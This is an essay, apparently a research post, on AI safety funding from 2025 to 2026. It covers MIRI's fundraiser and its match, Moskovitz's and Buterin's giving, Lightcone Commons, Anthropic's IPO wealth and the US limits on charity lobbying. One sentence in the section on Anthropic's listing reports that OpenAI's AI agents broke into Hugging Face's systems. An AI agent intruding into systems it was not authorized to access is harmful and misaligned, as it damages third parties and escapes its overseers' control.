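In a late 2025 update, Dickens wrote that studies of nationwide protests had made him more confident that peaceful protests help, though he had found no good evidence on small ones like PauseAI's. PauseAI US was again his favorite charity, in part because it organized letters to Congress. The AI Safety and Governance Fund had dropped out of his top group because he was unsure about its new project, a chatbot that discusses AI risk. He liked MIRI more than before. Its new book had done better than he expected, and he had been considering donating to MIRI for ten years, which he took as a sign that he would not soon change his mind.

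He had not found a grantmaker he was willing to follow, but he trusted the Survival and Flourishing Fund the most. The fund publishes suggestions for other donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), for example, lists where the fund's recommenders would have sent more money than Tallinn provided.

### Palisade Research, which both sides funded

Palisade Research demonstrates how AI systems can be used for attacks such as hacking, to show policymakers the danger. It was one of Dickens's top choices. An Open Philanthropy employee who had investigated a grant to Palisade commented under his 2024 review that Open Philanthropy had just recommended the grant, and was pleased that Dickens liked the group too. By his own rule of thumb, Dickens should have counted the recommendation against Palisade, but he still called it one of his favorites a year later.

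Open Philanthropy also funded Palisade, which shows it was willing to pay for some work meant to alarm officials. Palisade's demonstrations are meant to persuade, but other researchers can check them, and they do not commit a funder to any particular law. That may be why Palisade appealed to such different donors. Its 2025 support from SFF was similarly broad and did not depend on a single enthusiast: $477,000 came from the Main Track, $441,000 from the Freedom Track, and $216,000 from the synthetic average, which gave MIRI nothing.

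Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and was Palisade's largest backer in it. The fund lists $1,360,000 from Moskovitz for Palisade and $482,000 from Tallinn. Moskovitz's grants total about $29 million, nearly half of the round. They include $480,000 for PauseAI's global organization and $3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, whose head, Oliver Habryka, had complained that it could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy.

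Two years earlier, Moskovitz had said he did not want to answer for grants based on other people's judgment. The S-Process still relies on other people's judgment, but it lets a funder decide how much to trust each recommender and change the amounts at the end. He may have accepted it because of that control, or his views on the work may have changed. Some of his money was now going to a group that organizes protests for a pause in AI development, a demand much closer to MIRI's position than anything Palisade asks for.

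## MIRI's public fundraiser of December 2025

In December 2025, MIRI held its first public fundraiser since 2019. It asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million. The total included $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which MIRI could collect only if other donors matched it by the end of the year.

### How MIRI set the target

MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million by the end of the year and to have $10 million left if it raised nothing. Its median forecast for 2026 spending was $8 million. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it was $6 million short. SFF would supply up to $1.6 million of that, which left $4.4 million for other donors.

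The $8 million figure was rough because MIRI did not know how many people it would hire or which large projects it would take on, and it thought it might spend more than $10 million. It also set a stretch fundraising target of $10 million, which would have raised its reserves to $20 million, enough for two years at about $10 million a year.

The median forecast broke down as follows, in millions of dollars (the rows do not add up exactly because of rounding):

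| | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Research | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

In this fundraiser, "research" mostly meant work on governance, such as how countries could enforce a halt to AI development. Donations would have funded very little alignment research.

With $10 million, MIRI could have operated for 15 months at its forecast rate of spending, so it did not need the $6 million to survive. The campaign mattered more for hiring. MIRI had about seven people working on communications and did not know whether it could afford one or two more, or many more. It wanted, for example, someone to measure which arguments persuaded people, and people with policy experience to turn its governance research into proposals that politicians could use immediately.

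The main achievement MIRI could point to was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI wrote that interviews with them had received millions of views, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It did not name the members and acknowledged that it was too early to be confident about the book's impact. MIRI expected no net income from the book, and had spent far more on producing and promoting it than the book had earned.

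In an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about how to judge MIRI's plans, a MIRI employee wrote that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less of their money to MIRI. A reader replied that other charities with changing projects still have to tell donors which past ones worked and what they cost. MIRI was asking donors for a good deal of trust, which its old supporters had more reason to give than strangers did.

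### What a matched dollar was worth

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) matched gifts to MIRI one for one, up to about $1.6 million. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a group that raises only part of the required amount still gets that part matched, so each dollar donors gave up to that limit brought MIRI two dollars.

How much a donation in December would bring MIRI depended on what other people gave. If they gave $1.6 million, MIRI would get the whole match anyway, and an extra $1,000 would bring it only $1,000. If they fell well short, the same gift would bring it $2,000. A donor who thought the two outcomes equally likely should have expected the gift to bring MIRI $1,500.

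Donors eventually gave $1.8 million, about $200,000 over the limit. MIRI's first count, in January 2026, was just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the limit. The total rose after MIRI added late items such as mailed checks, employers' matching gifts and grants from donor-advised funds, some of which it received in early 2026. SFF's published rules require the charity to receive the money before the deadline. If SFF applied them strictly, the eligible gifts may have barely passed the limit, in which case some of the gifts on the last day did count double.

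Donors also ask whether a match is "counterfactual", meaning that the charity would not get the matching money without their gifts. Someone who worked part-time for SFF wrote on LessWrong that MIRI's match was "pretty counterfactual", because the unclaimed money would go back to Jaan Tallinn if MIRI failed to raise enough. But the same person guessed that SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI had never asked for a match.

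MIRI could probably have received most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant without conditions if it had applied for an ordinary grant. Asking for a match gave it extra weight in SFF's calculations and gave donors a reason to act before a deadline, but it also risked losing the grant. SFF's grant list marks the full $1,607,000 as conditional. By December MIRI had already made that choice, and donors' gifts did determine how much it received.

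Even a match that is counterfactual in this sense may not double the good a donor does, because the matching money could have done good somewhere else. Suppose a dollar does *m* units of good at MIRI and would have done *a* units wherever Tallinn spent it instead. A donated dollar that brings in a matching dollar then adds

*m* + (*m* − *a*)

units of good. If the alternative is half as good as MIRI, the donor's dollar does 1.5 times as much as it would without a match. If the alternative is equally good, the match adds nothing. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, a forum post on the general problem, makes the related point that a match is worth most to donors whose values differ from the matcher's.

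The Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how its 2025 evaluators would have distributed more money than Tallinn provided. Of an extra $15 million, they would have given $160,000 to MIRI, compared with $1.21 million to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and $950,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio. Any matching money that MIRI failed to claim would therefore probably have gone mostly to other groups, if Tallinn gave it away that year at all. (His budget was flexible, according to the part-time SFF worker.) A donor could treat the match as close to a doubling if they thought MIRI was much better than those groups, but had little reason to care about it if they thought them all about equally good.

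### A slow start and a rush at the end

Well into the campaign, Mueller (2025) noted in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* on LessWrong that MIRI's progress bar stood at only $547,024. Half of that was matching money, so donors had given about $273,000. A commenter extended the trend to December 31 and got $368,000. At that rate, MIRI would miss its target and lose about $1.2 million of the match, which the commenter called "borderline catastrophic".

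Readers found it odd that MIRI was not promoting the campaign harder. One guessed that MIRI had other funders ready to step in, but called this pure speculation.

The extrapolation was far too low because it assumed that donors give at a steady pace. Mueller had expected more gifts near the end of the year, when the deadlines for that year's US tax deductions and for the match both fell. MIRI later counted $514,853 in gifts from before December 25 and $1,287,584 from that day on. It received $582,427 on December 31 alone, nearly a third of the total. The alarm may have helped a little, since the commenter who made the extrapolation also posted about the campaign on Twitter and gave about $1,000.

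By MIRI's final count, individual donors gave $1,802,437. With $1.6 million from SFF, the total was $3,402,437, or 56.7% of the target. MIRI's text also gives a total of $3,409,437, which is the sum with SFF's exact grant of $1,607,000 instead of the rounded figure. Excluding the match, donors gave 41% of the $4.4 million that MIRI had wanted from them.

The fundraiser brought MIRI's expected reserves to about $13.4 million, enough for 20 months at the forecast rate of spending. MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for more money, but that changed when two donors gave $12.9 million early in the year.

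### Old donors and new ones

About 350 people gave, an average of roughly $5,100 each. MIRI reported that 155 of them had given before and provided 62% of the money, while 195 were new and provided 38%. Applied to the $1.8 million in direct gifts, those shares give the following estimates:

| | Donors | Total given | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | $1,118,000 | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | $685,000 | $3,500 |

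Only about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, so most gave much less than these averages. One or two of the largest gifts could account for much of the difference between the groups, but MIRI did not publish their sizes.

The returning donors are the best evidence that some people who had funded research would also fund advocacy. In total, they gave nearly twice as much as all of MIRI's donors gave in the 2019 campaign. MIRI had announced its change of course almost two years earlier, so they had had plenty of time to learn about it.

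The number of old donors MIRI lost is harder to determine. The 2019 campaign had 259 donors, so even if all 155 returning donors had been among them, at least 104 did not give in December 2025. The number is probably higher, since some of the 155 must have last given in other years. However, MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one, so a few of the missing donors may have given anonymously. Nobody seems to have asked the missing donors whether they objected to advocacy. Some may have changed jobs, lost money or found another cause, and any charity that goes six years without a campaign will lose touch with supporters.

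More than half of the donors were new to MIRI. They may have come because of the book, although MIRI did not say how they had heard of the campaign. The campaign did not attract more donors than MIRI had in its best years as a research group. It had 358 donors in 2017, by one of its counts, and 348 in 2018. After a bestseller and millions of views, new donors had roughly replaced those who stopped giving. Few people who hear an argument on a podcast will send money to the organization behind it, and MIRI mainly wanted them to put pressure on governments.

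### Was it MIRI's best fundraiser?

MIRI called the result the strongest in its history. That is true of the total, but the SFF match supplied 47% of it. Donors' own gifts were larger in 2017:

| Campaign | Donors' own gifts | Matching money | Total | Donors | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.20M | $0.30M | $2.50M | 358 | $6,200 |
| 2018 | $0.60M | $0.35M | $0.95M | 348 | $1,700 |
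| 2019 | $0.56M | $0.05M | $0.60M | 259 | $2,100 |
| 2025 | $1.80M | $1.60M | $3.40M | about 350 | $5,100 |

The figures for the earlier years come from MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) and the review it published after the 2019 campaign. The split between gifts and matching money is approximate, partly because employers' matching gifts fall under different headings in different years. In a separate post, MIRI (2018) reported 341 donors in 2017. US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between 2017 and 2025, so the 2017 total would be worth about $3.3 million in 2025 dollars, almost as much as MIRI raised in the December 2025 fundraiser with a much larger match.

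However, 2017 was exceptional. Cryptocurrency prices were booming, and 66% of the money came in that form. Vitalik Buterin alone gave $763,970, and without his gift the total would have been about $1.4 million, less than in 2025. In 2018, after prices had fallen, holders of cryptocurrency supplied only about 6% of the total. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency markets were also down for much of the last quarter of 2025, and thought this might have reduced such gifts again. The 2018 and 2019 campaigns may therefore be fairer comparisons, and donors gave about three times as much in 2025 as in either of them.

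Other differences make it hard to isolate the effect of the pivot. The 2025 campaign had a much larger match than any earlier one, which probably encouraged people to give. It was also MIRI's first formal fundraiser in six years, so some supporters may have set money aside for it. But MIRI had $10 million in reserves, and some donors may have decided that smaller groups needed their money more.

The $6 million target is a poor measure of what donors thought of the pivot. MIRI based it on its budget rather than on past donations, and donors would have had to give twice as much as in 2017 to reach it. Lightcone Infrastructure also fell short, and its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised toward a goal of $2 million. Lightcone, which built the website for MIRI's book, probably appealed to many of the same people, and most of its work is not advocacy.

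### The comparison with FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that does technical research on AI safety, won more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That was nearly nine times what MIRI's campaign raised. Its main funders were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an association of leading AI companies. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

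The two sums measure different things, so the ninefold gap between them doesn't show how much more donors valued research than advocacy. MIRI's figure covers one month of a public appeal, while FAR.AI's covers a year of large institutional grants, including commitments that may be paid out over several years. FAR.AI also planned to spend some of the money on fellowships, workshops and a new technical governance division that would work with policymakers, so not all of it was for technical research. Adding the two large gifts of early 2026 to MIRI's total shrinks the gap to less than two to one.

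The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the one named funder that supported both groups in 2025. It recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI and $919,000 for FAR.AI, but its support for FAR.AI was broader. SFF reports that $676,000 of FAR.AI's grant came from the synthetic average, which gave MIRI nothing. Such broad appeal gives an organization an advantage with institutions where several people must agree.

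FAR.AI's SFF grant also included a match of only 25 cents on the dollar, up to $719,000, so FAR.AI would have to raise almost $2.9 million from others to claim all of it. That was a modest requirement for a group with several large institutional funders, whose grants can count toward an SFF match. MIRI had to raise its matching money mostly from 350 individuals, who gave an average of about $5,000.

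## Moskovitz's gift to MIRI and Buterin's objection to advocacy, 2026

MIRI's December campaign ended $2.6 million short of its target. Early in 2026, two donors gave it five times the shortfall. One was Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had once been the largest funder of MIRI's research. In March, another past supporter of MIRI, Vitalik Buterin, publicly objected to advocacy that his money had funded at a different organization.

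### $12.9 million from two donors

The anonymous donor contacted MIRI in January and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal. That was close to what MIRI needed, since by its first count it was about $2.8 million short. Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The last column of the table shows how long each sum would last at $8 million a year, MIRI's median forecast for its 2026 spending:

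| Source | Amount | Compared with December's direct gifts | Months of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual donors, December 2025 | $1.8M | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | $1.6M | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| Total | $16.3M | 9.0 | 24.5 |

MIRI would have needed more than 1,900 extra donors giving the December average to raise as much as Moskovitz gave. His gift would bring MIRI's reserves to about $26.3 million, including the $10 million it already expected to have. That would last 3.3 years at the forecast rate of spending, or 2.6 years if spending rose to $10 million a year. MIRI described the gift as roughly tripling its reserves and said it could now hire more confidently and carry out more ambitious plans.

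Moskovitz's gift was larger than any single grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI's research, though the largest of those, $7.7 million in 2020, was worth almost as much after adjusting for inflation. Moskovitz supplied 61% of the $16.3 million, so MIRI depended on one source about as much as it had in 2020, when it expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget.

### What Moskovitz has said

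In its announcement, MIRI thanks Moskovitz but does not say why he made the gift or whether Coefficient Giving recommended it. MIRI names him rather than his foundation, but that doesn't settle the second question, since a charity may thank the person behind a gift whichever account it came from. Coefficient Giving's own pages would not settle it either, because, as a commenter in a forum thread started by Dalva pointed out, the organization used to publish its grants but now features only selected ones.

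Moskovitz has been much more open about his view of AI. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article from November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Cari Tuna had invested in the company "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. His statement did not mention MIRI. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure referred grant applicants that summer to a recent essay by Moskovitz for his views on giving.

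Moskovitz may have given the money because he had come to agree with MIRI. His call for a slowdown fits that explanation, as does the $480,000 he gave PauseAI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. But he called for the slowdown months after the gift, and a slowdown by the leading companies is much less than the international halt MIRI wants. He could also have thought MIRI's demand went too far and still wanted more people to hear its warning.

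Or Moskovitz may simply have had more to give. A commenter in the same forum thread quoted him as saying that he and Tuna were "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories", and another attributed the increase partly to growth in his investments. Berger (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's total had already risen by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion. A donor whose budget grows that quickly will fund groups that previously just missed out, even if his opinion of them hasn't improved. Ten million dollars is also less striking beside his other giving. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), from an outlet hostile to effective altruism, mentions a $160 million commitment by Coefficient Giving to an AI safety group called Resolution.

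If Moskovitz made the gift without Coefficient Giving, it may have been because its staff would have turned MIRI down, or because he didn't want its other grantees associated with MIRI's demands. If the staff recommended the gift, they had become much more willing to back outspoken advocacy than they were in 2024. The public evidence fits either possibility, and the two have nearly opposite implications for other advocacy groups hoping for a grant.

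Moskovitz's earlier comments make the gift more surprising. In 2024, when he was worried about his reputation, he criticized the rationalist community, where MIRI has its roots, for making room for things he objected to. He wrote that he could not control the effective altruism community's norms but could control "whether I fuel it". By 2026 he had either changed his mind about funding such groups or decided that MIRI's new work was worth an exception.

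### Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

Buterin is also one of MIRI's largest supporters, listed in its *Top Contributors* at $5,411,216. The dispute he made public in March 2026 concerned a far larger gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the 2023 pause letter. FLI made grants and did public outreach on several catastrophic risks. It did not begin as a research lab, so it did not pivot as MIRI did. MIRI's list also includes $412,252 from FLI.

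In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin half of all the tokens in existence to promote it. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he expected the bubble to burst and hurried to get rid of them. He exchanged some for ether and donated the proceeds, then gave half of the remaining tokens to an Indian medical relief effort and the other half to FLI.

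Few people were trading the tokens, so Buterin assumed that selling a large amount would drive the price down. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that he thought FLI might get $10 million to $25 million. It got about $500 million.

Buterin said that FLI had shown him a roadmap at the time. It covered the major risks to humanity's survival from biology, nuclear weapons and AI, along with efforts to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He said FLI had since moved to cultural and political action on AI. He no longer wanted people to take his gift as a sign that he agreed with it.

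Buterin's main objection was that large, well-funded political campaigns can "easily lead to unintended outcomes". One of his examples was a rule requiring makers of AI models or DNA synthesis equipment to build in safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. He thought people could easily get around such safeguards. A government that had relied on them might then ban open-source systems, whose users can change the software themselves, or put one approved company in charge of AI. The public would have less freedom, and the solution would still break easily. He also thought that such campaigns "make the rest of the world your enemy".

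Open Philanthropy's staff feared that advocacy would backfire, mostly because clumsy advocates would lose officials' trust and fail, whereas Buterin worried about what would happen if advocates won. More skilled lobbyists would address the first concern but could make the second worse.

FLI's defense is known only from Buterin's account. According to him, FLI said that the situation had changed since 2021. Artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) had become the pressing issue, and FLI needed to counter the large sums that AI companies were spending on lobbying. FLI did not immediately reply to CoinDesk's request for comment (CoinDesk, 2026). The sums on both sides had become large. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October, election committees that favor AI safety were a major source of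 money in the midterm campaigns. FLI could cite this to show that influencing AI policy is expensive, but it could also show that Buterin's fear of "big money pools" was coming true.

Buterin approved of some of FLI's work. According to CoinDesk, he was "heartened" by a declaration on "pro-human" AI that had brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians from several parts of the world. He also approved of FLI's research on how to prevent AI from concentrating power. Both are forms of influence, so he seems to object to campaigns that ask governments for strong controls more than to advocacy in general.

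Buterin's recent funding includes about $40 million for secure hardware and for systems that improve privacy and cybersecurity. He wants to develop tools that help society defend itself when powerful technology is widely available. How good an alternative to advocacy this is depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from criminals, or from governments and companies that gain too much control, then better defenses for everyone address it directly, and a powerful regulator might add to the danger. MIRI thinks the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control. Someone who believes that would expect such a system to get past almost any defense, and would see a halt to AI development as the only protection that works.

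Buterin's criticism applies only partly to MIRI's plan. A halt does not rely on AI models refusing bad requests, so his point about weak safeguards is not relevant. But governments would have to enforce a halt, probably by monitoring advanced chips and restricting who may use them in large numbers, so his concern about authoritarian control fully applies. His argument is also mostly about what could go wrong, and CryptoPotato reports no case in which FLI's campaigns had already had the effects he feared.

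### What a group owes the donors it already has

A donor in Buterin's position has little recourse under US law. A donor who wants to restrict a gift to a particular purpose generally has to make that a condition of the gift. Otherwise the charity may spend it on anything within its mission, and a mission such as reducing catastrophic risks covers both laboratory research and a publicity campaign. Buterin says he saw a roadmap, which would not normally count as a condition.

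A group may still have a moral duty to such a donor. Charities show people their plans to persuade them to give, so it seems unfair to treat those plans as irrelevant once the money arrives. Buterin also had little time to negotiate terms, because he was trying to dispose of the tokens before they became worthless.

Donors who leave a gift unrestricted, however, usually trust the group's judgment, including about when to change course. If FLI sincerely concluded that AI had become much more urgent than nuclear weapons, following the 2021 roadmap would have meant spending money on what it thought was the wrong problem. MIRI's leaders faced this choice when they lost faith in their research. They could have kept paying for work they expected to fail. That would have followed the wording of old appeals but done nothing for the donors' aim of preventing a catastrophe.

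Buterin thought he was giving at most $25 million, 5% of what FLI received. He might well have asked for more detailed commitments before giving $500 million, so FLI had a reason to consult him about the rest. But he says he expected most of the tokens' value to vanish. FLI sold them for much more than he thought possible, so it could argue that he lost nothing he had counted on.

As a grantmaker, FLI could have suited both sides by paying other organizations to carry out the parts of the roadmap it no longer wanted to lead, such as work on biological risks, and spending only the remainder on campaigns. A research group that has closed its program cannot do this as easily, but it can tell its major donors before it changes course and offer to pass unspent money to someone still doing the old work. Buterin raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before he went public. Neither CryptoPotato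 nor CoinDesk reports that he asked for any money back.

The same question applies to MIRI, which described his $4.4 million gift in 2021 as support for its research program. MIRI spent $12.1 million in 2021 and 2022, before the pivot, so it could reasonably say that his money had gone to research. MIRI also received a larger gift in 2021 from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. That case is harder, because at least $10.6 million of the gift was left when the pivot began. The donor's published conditions limited when MIRI could spend the money but not what it could spend it on, so most of the gift was available for work that MIRI had not planned when it accepted it.

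People who gave in December 2025 or later have much less reason to feel misled, because MIRI's appeal said that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022 and that it had since "pivoted to raising an alarm". Still, MIRI has changed direction several times, and its announcement mentions no conditions on Moskovitz's $10 million. If it changed again within the next year or two, it could spend his money on something he never considered. He could have guarded against this by paying in yearly installments, but MIRI would then have been less able to offer new employees secure jobs.

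### New money for communications

MIRI had little need for another large campaign in December 2026. If it spent $8 million that year, it would have about $18 million left, slightly more than the two years of reserves it likes to hold. If it spent $10 million, it would have somewhat less than two years of reserves. MIRI had mentioned no new fundraiser in the updates it posted by September, but its 2025 campaign did not start until December. The updates show MIRI expanding its public work, with a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of its book.

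Coefficient Giving was also preparing to spend more on public persuasion. Its job advertisement for a *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, with a deadline of January 19, 2026, says that officials and the public "will need a much better understanding" of the challenges of advanced AI. The person hired could fund polling, coalition building, training for spokespeople, and advertising campaigns. The advertisement encourages people with experience in advocacy or election campaigns who have never made a grant to apply. That partly addresses Jason Green-Lowe's complaint, made when the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, that too few grantmakers understood politics.

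The job requirements still reflected the old caution, as applicants had to be able to "anticipate how communications efforts might backfire". The person hired would look for campaigns to fund and also advise colleagues on how a grant or public statement might come across. Most of the work would be active grantmaking of the kind Luke Muehlhauser had described, which offers little to an established group like MIRI.

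In the summer of 2026, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets large donors bypass institutional caution by choosing evaluators to follow or picking grantees themselves. It uses technology developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When two donors want to support the same group, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one donor has $10 million to give, another has $5 million, and both want a campaign group to get $300,000, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000. If only the first donor wants the group to get more, that donor pays the extra.

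No donor or evaluator can block another's grant, and lobbying groups without charity status may apply. The evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23. His tentative donor list included about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, who would pay only if others gave $10 million. The other pledges, including Moskovitz's, came to about $14 million, so Tallinn's condition looked likely to be met.

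As in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Moskovitz would keep control of his money while drawing on other people's judgment. He can see nearly all the evaluations on the platform before he commits any money, and he can give less if he does not trust them.

Lightcone Commons also drew attention from people who advise other donors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, had not found time to update his annual guide to nonprofits, so *Giving Tuesday*, published on December 1, focused on the platform instead (Mowshowitz, 2026). He is one of the platform's evaluators, who earn 2% of the money they direct.

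### Anthropic's listing

The largest new source of money may be Anthropic. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story from November 22, reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. In October, Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) estimated that the company's pledge could be worth about $100 billion if investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, which would make the pledge worth about $75 billion.

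Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Most of the money will probably go to causes unrelated to AI, but even one-thousandth of it would be $40 million a year, twice Tristan Williams's estimate of what AI safety advocacy received from all donors in 2025.

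Stan argues that this would make independent scrutiny of AI depend on the value of AI companies. The article's example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If AI shares crashed, groups like Redwood could lose funding even if AI remained just as dangerous.

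The conflict is greater for a group like MIRI, because an international halt would probably wipe out much of its donors' wealth in AI shares. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer removes their private interest in the share price, but a higher price would still give the nonprofit more money to give away.

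So far that has not stopped Moskovitz or Tallinn, the best-known donors with a stake in Anthropic. Both invested in the company early and have since funded groups that want to halt or pause the development of more powerful AI. But many of the employees who became rich in November still work there, and they would be funding campaigns against their own work.

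## Separate lobbying organizations and political money, 2023 to 2026

After the gifts of early 2026, MIRI had about $26 million in reserves, but as a charity it could spend only a small part of its budget on lobbying and nothing on elections. Groups that wanted to do more needed a separate organization, which can spend more freely on politics but has a harder time raising money. By July 2026 one such organization, Public First Action, had raised about $100 million for AI safety politics. It wanted much milder policies than the halt MIRI sought, and it has not named the donors who gave most of the money.

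### How much a charity may lobby

By default, a US charity falls under the "substantial part" test, which sets no fixed limit on lobbying. The IRS looks at all the facts and circumstances, including how much money the charity spends on lobbying and how much time its paid staff and volunteers give to it. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. It then owes tax on all its income for the year, plus 5% of what it spent on lobbying. Managers who approved the spending, knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption, can owe another 5%.

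A charity can instead choose a formula, known as the 501(h) election, by filing a form at any time during the tax year. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale, which depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes:

| Part of yearly spending | Share it may use for lobbying | Most this part can add |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
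| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| From $1.5 million to $17 million | 5% | $775,000 |
| Above $17 million | Nothing more | $0 |

Suppose a charity spends $8 million, MIRI's median forecast for 2026. The first $1.5 million allows $225,000 of lobbying, and 5% of the remaining $6.5 million adds $325,000, for a total of $550,000, or just under 7% of the budget. According to MultiState, a government relations firm, no more than a quarter of that total, here $137,500, may go to appeals that ask the public to put pressure on lawmakers.

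The penalties under the formula are also milder. If the same charity spent $750,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $200,000 above its limit, or $50,000. It would risk its exemption only if it lobbied excessively over a four-year period. The formula counts only spending, so volunteers can lobby for a charity without using up its allowance.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent about $160,000 per employee and had two lobbyists. At that rate, $550,000 would pay for three lobbyists at MIRI. MIRI's staff have said, correctly, that charity status limits its work in Washington, but the law would let MIRI run a lobbying team at least as large as CAIP's.

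The limit is much more restrictive for a group that exists mainly to lobby. A charity with CAIP's budget of $1.6 million could spend only $230,000 on lobbying. Growth doesn't help much, because the limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million.

### What does not count as lobbying

Much of what people call advocacy is not lobbying under tax law. IRS guidance (copy kept by the B. H. Roberts Foundation) allows charities to hold educational meetings, distribute educational materials and discuss public policy in an educational way without risking their tax exemption. Political Law Briefing (2026), a legal guide, calls the substantial part test "vague" and says charities that choose the formula also get specific definitions of lobbying.

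Under those definitions, a message to a lawmaker generally counts as lobbying if it takes a position on specific legislation. A message to the public generally counts only if it also urges people to contact lawmakers. MIRI can therefore publish a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence and spend as much as it likes promoting the book. If MIRI asked readers to call their senators about a particular bill, the cost would come out of the $137,500. Talking to a federal agency about a regulation does not count as lobbying, because a regulation is not legislation.

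Under the Treasury regulations for the formula, a treaty counts as legislation only once the US government begins to negotiate it. Until then, MIRI can campaign for its main demand, an international agreement to halt AI development, without using its lobbying allowance. Asking Congress to pass something, such as a resolution in support, would still use the allowance.

Most of the outreach MIRI has described is publicity or education. The ban on taking part in elections probably restricts a group with these plans more than the limit on lobbying does.

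### What a separate organization gains and loses

A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, including by giving money to a super PAC. It can also usually keep its large donors' identities private, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The main cost of giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity is the lost tax deduction. If the deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, giving about $154,000 to a charity costs the donor the same after tax as giving $100,000 to a 501(c)(4).

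Tristan Williams, the former CAIP fellow, estimated that the restrictions on private foundations and donor-advised funds put about 38% of American giving out of reach. That figure is better read as an upper limit, since both can pay for some charitable work by these groups. But the remaining 62% is harder to raise than it would be for a charity, because many of those donors would lose a tax deduction.

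A national average is also a poor guide to AI safety, where a few people supply much of the money. Where those people keep their money matters more. Coefficient Giving, for example, can pay for lobbying through its own 501(c)(4). Anthropic's newly rich employees still have to decide where to put their money, and one who puts shares into a donor-advised fund to get a deduction this year can no longer use that money for a super PAC.

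### The Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and MIRI

A group can reduce these drawbacks by running two organizations, a charity and a 501(c)(4). The charity uses tax-deductible gifts to publish research and educate the public, while the 501(c)(4) lobbies with other money. The two must keep separate accounts so that the charity does not pay for the 501(c)(4)'s political work.

The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a separate sister organization for lobbying, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Action Fund's best-documented supporter is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which awarded it about $4 million from 2023 to 2025, including matching pledges. Most of that money came from Jaan Tallinn, who was already one of the field's main donors, so the Action Fund gave an existing supporter a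 way to pay for lobbying.

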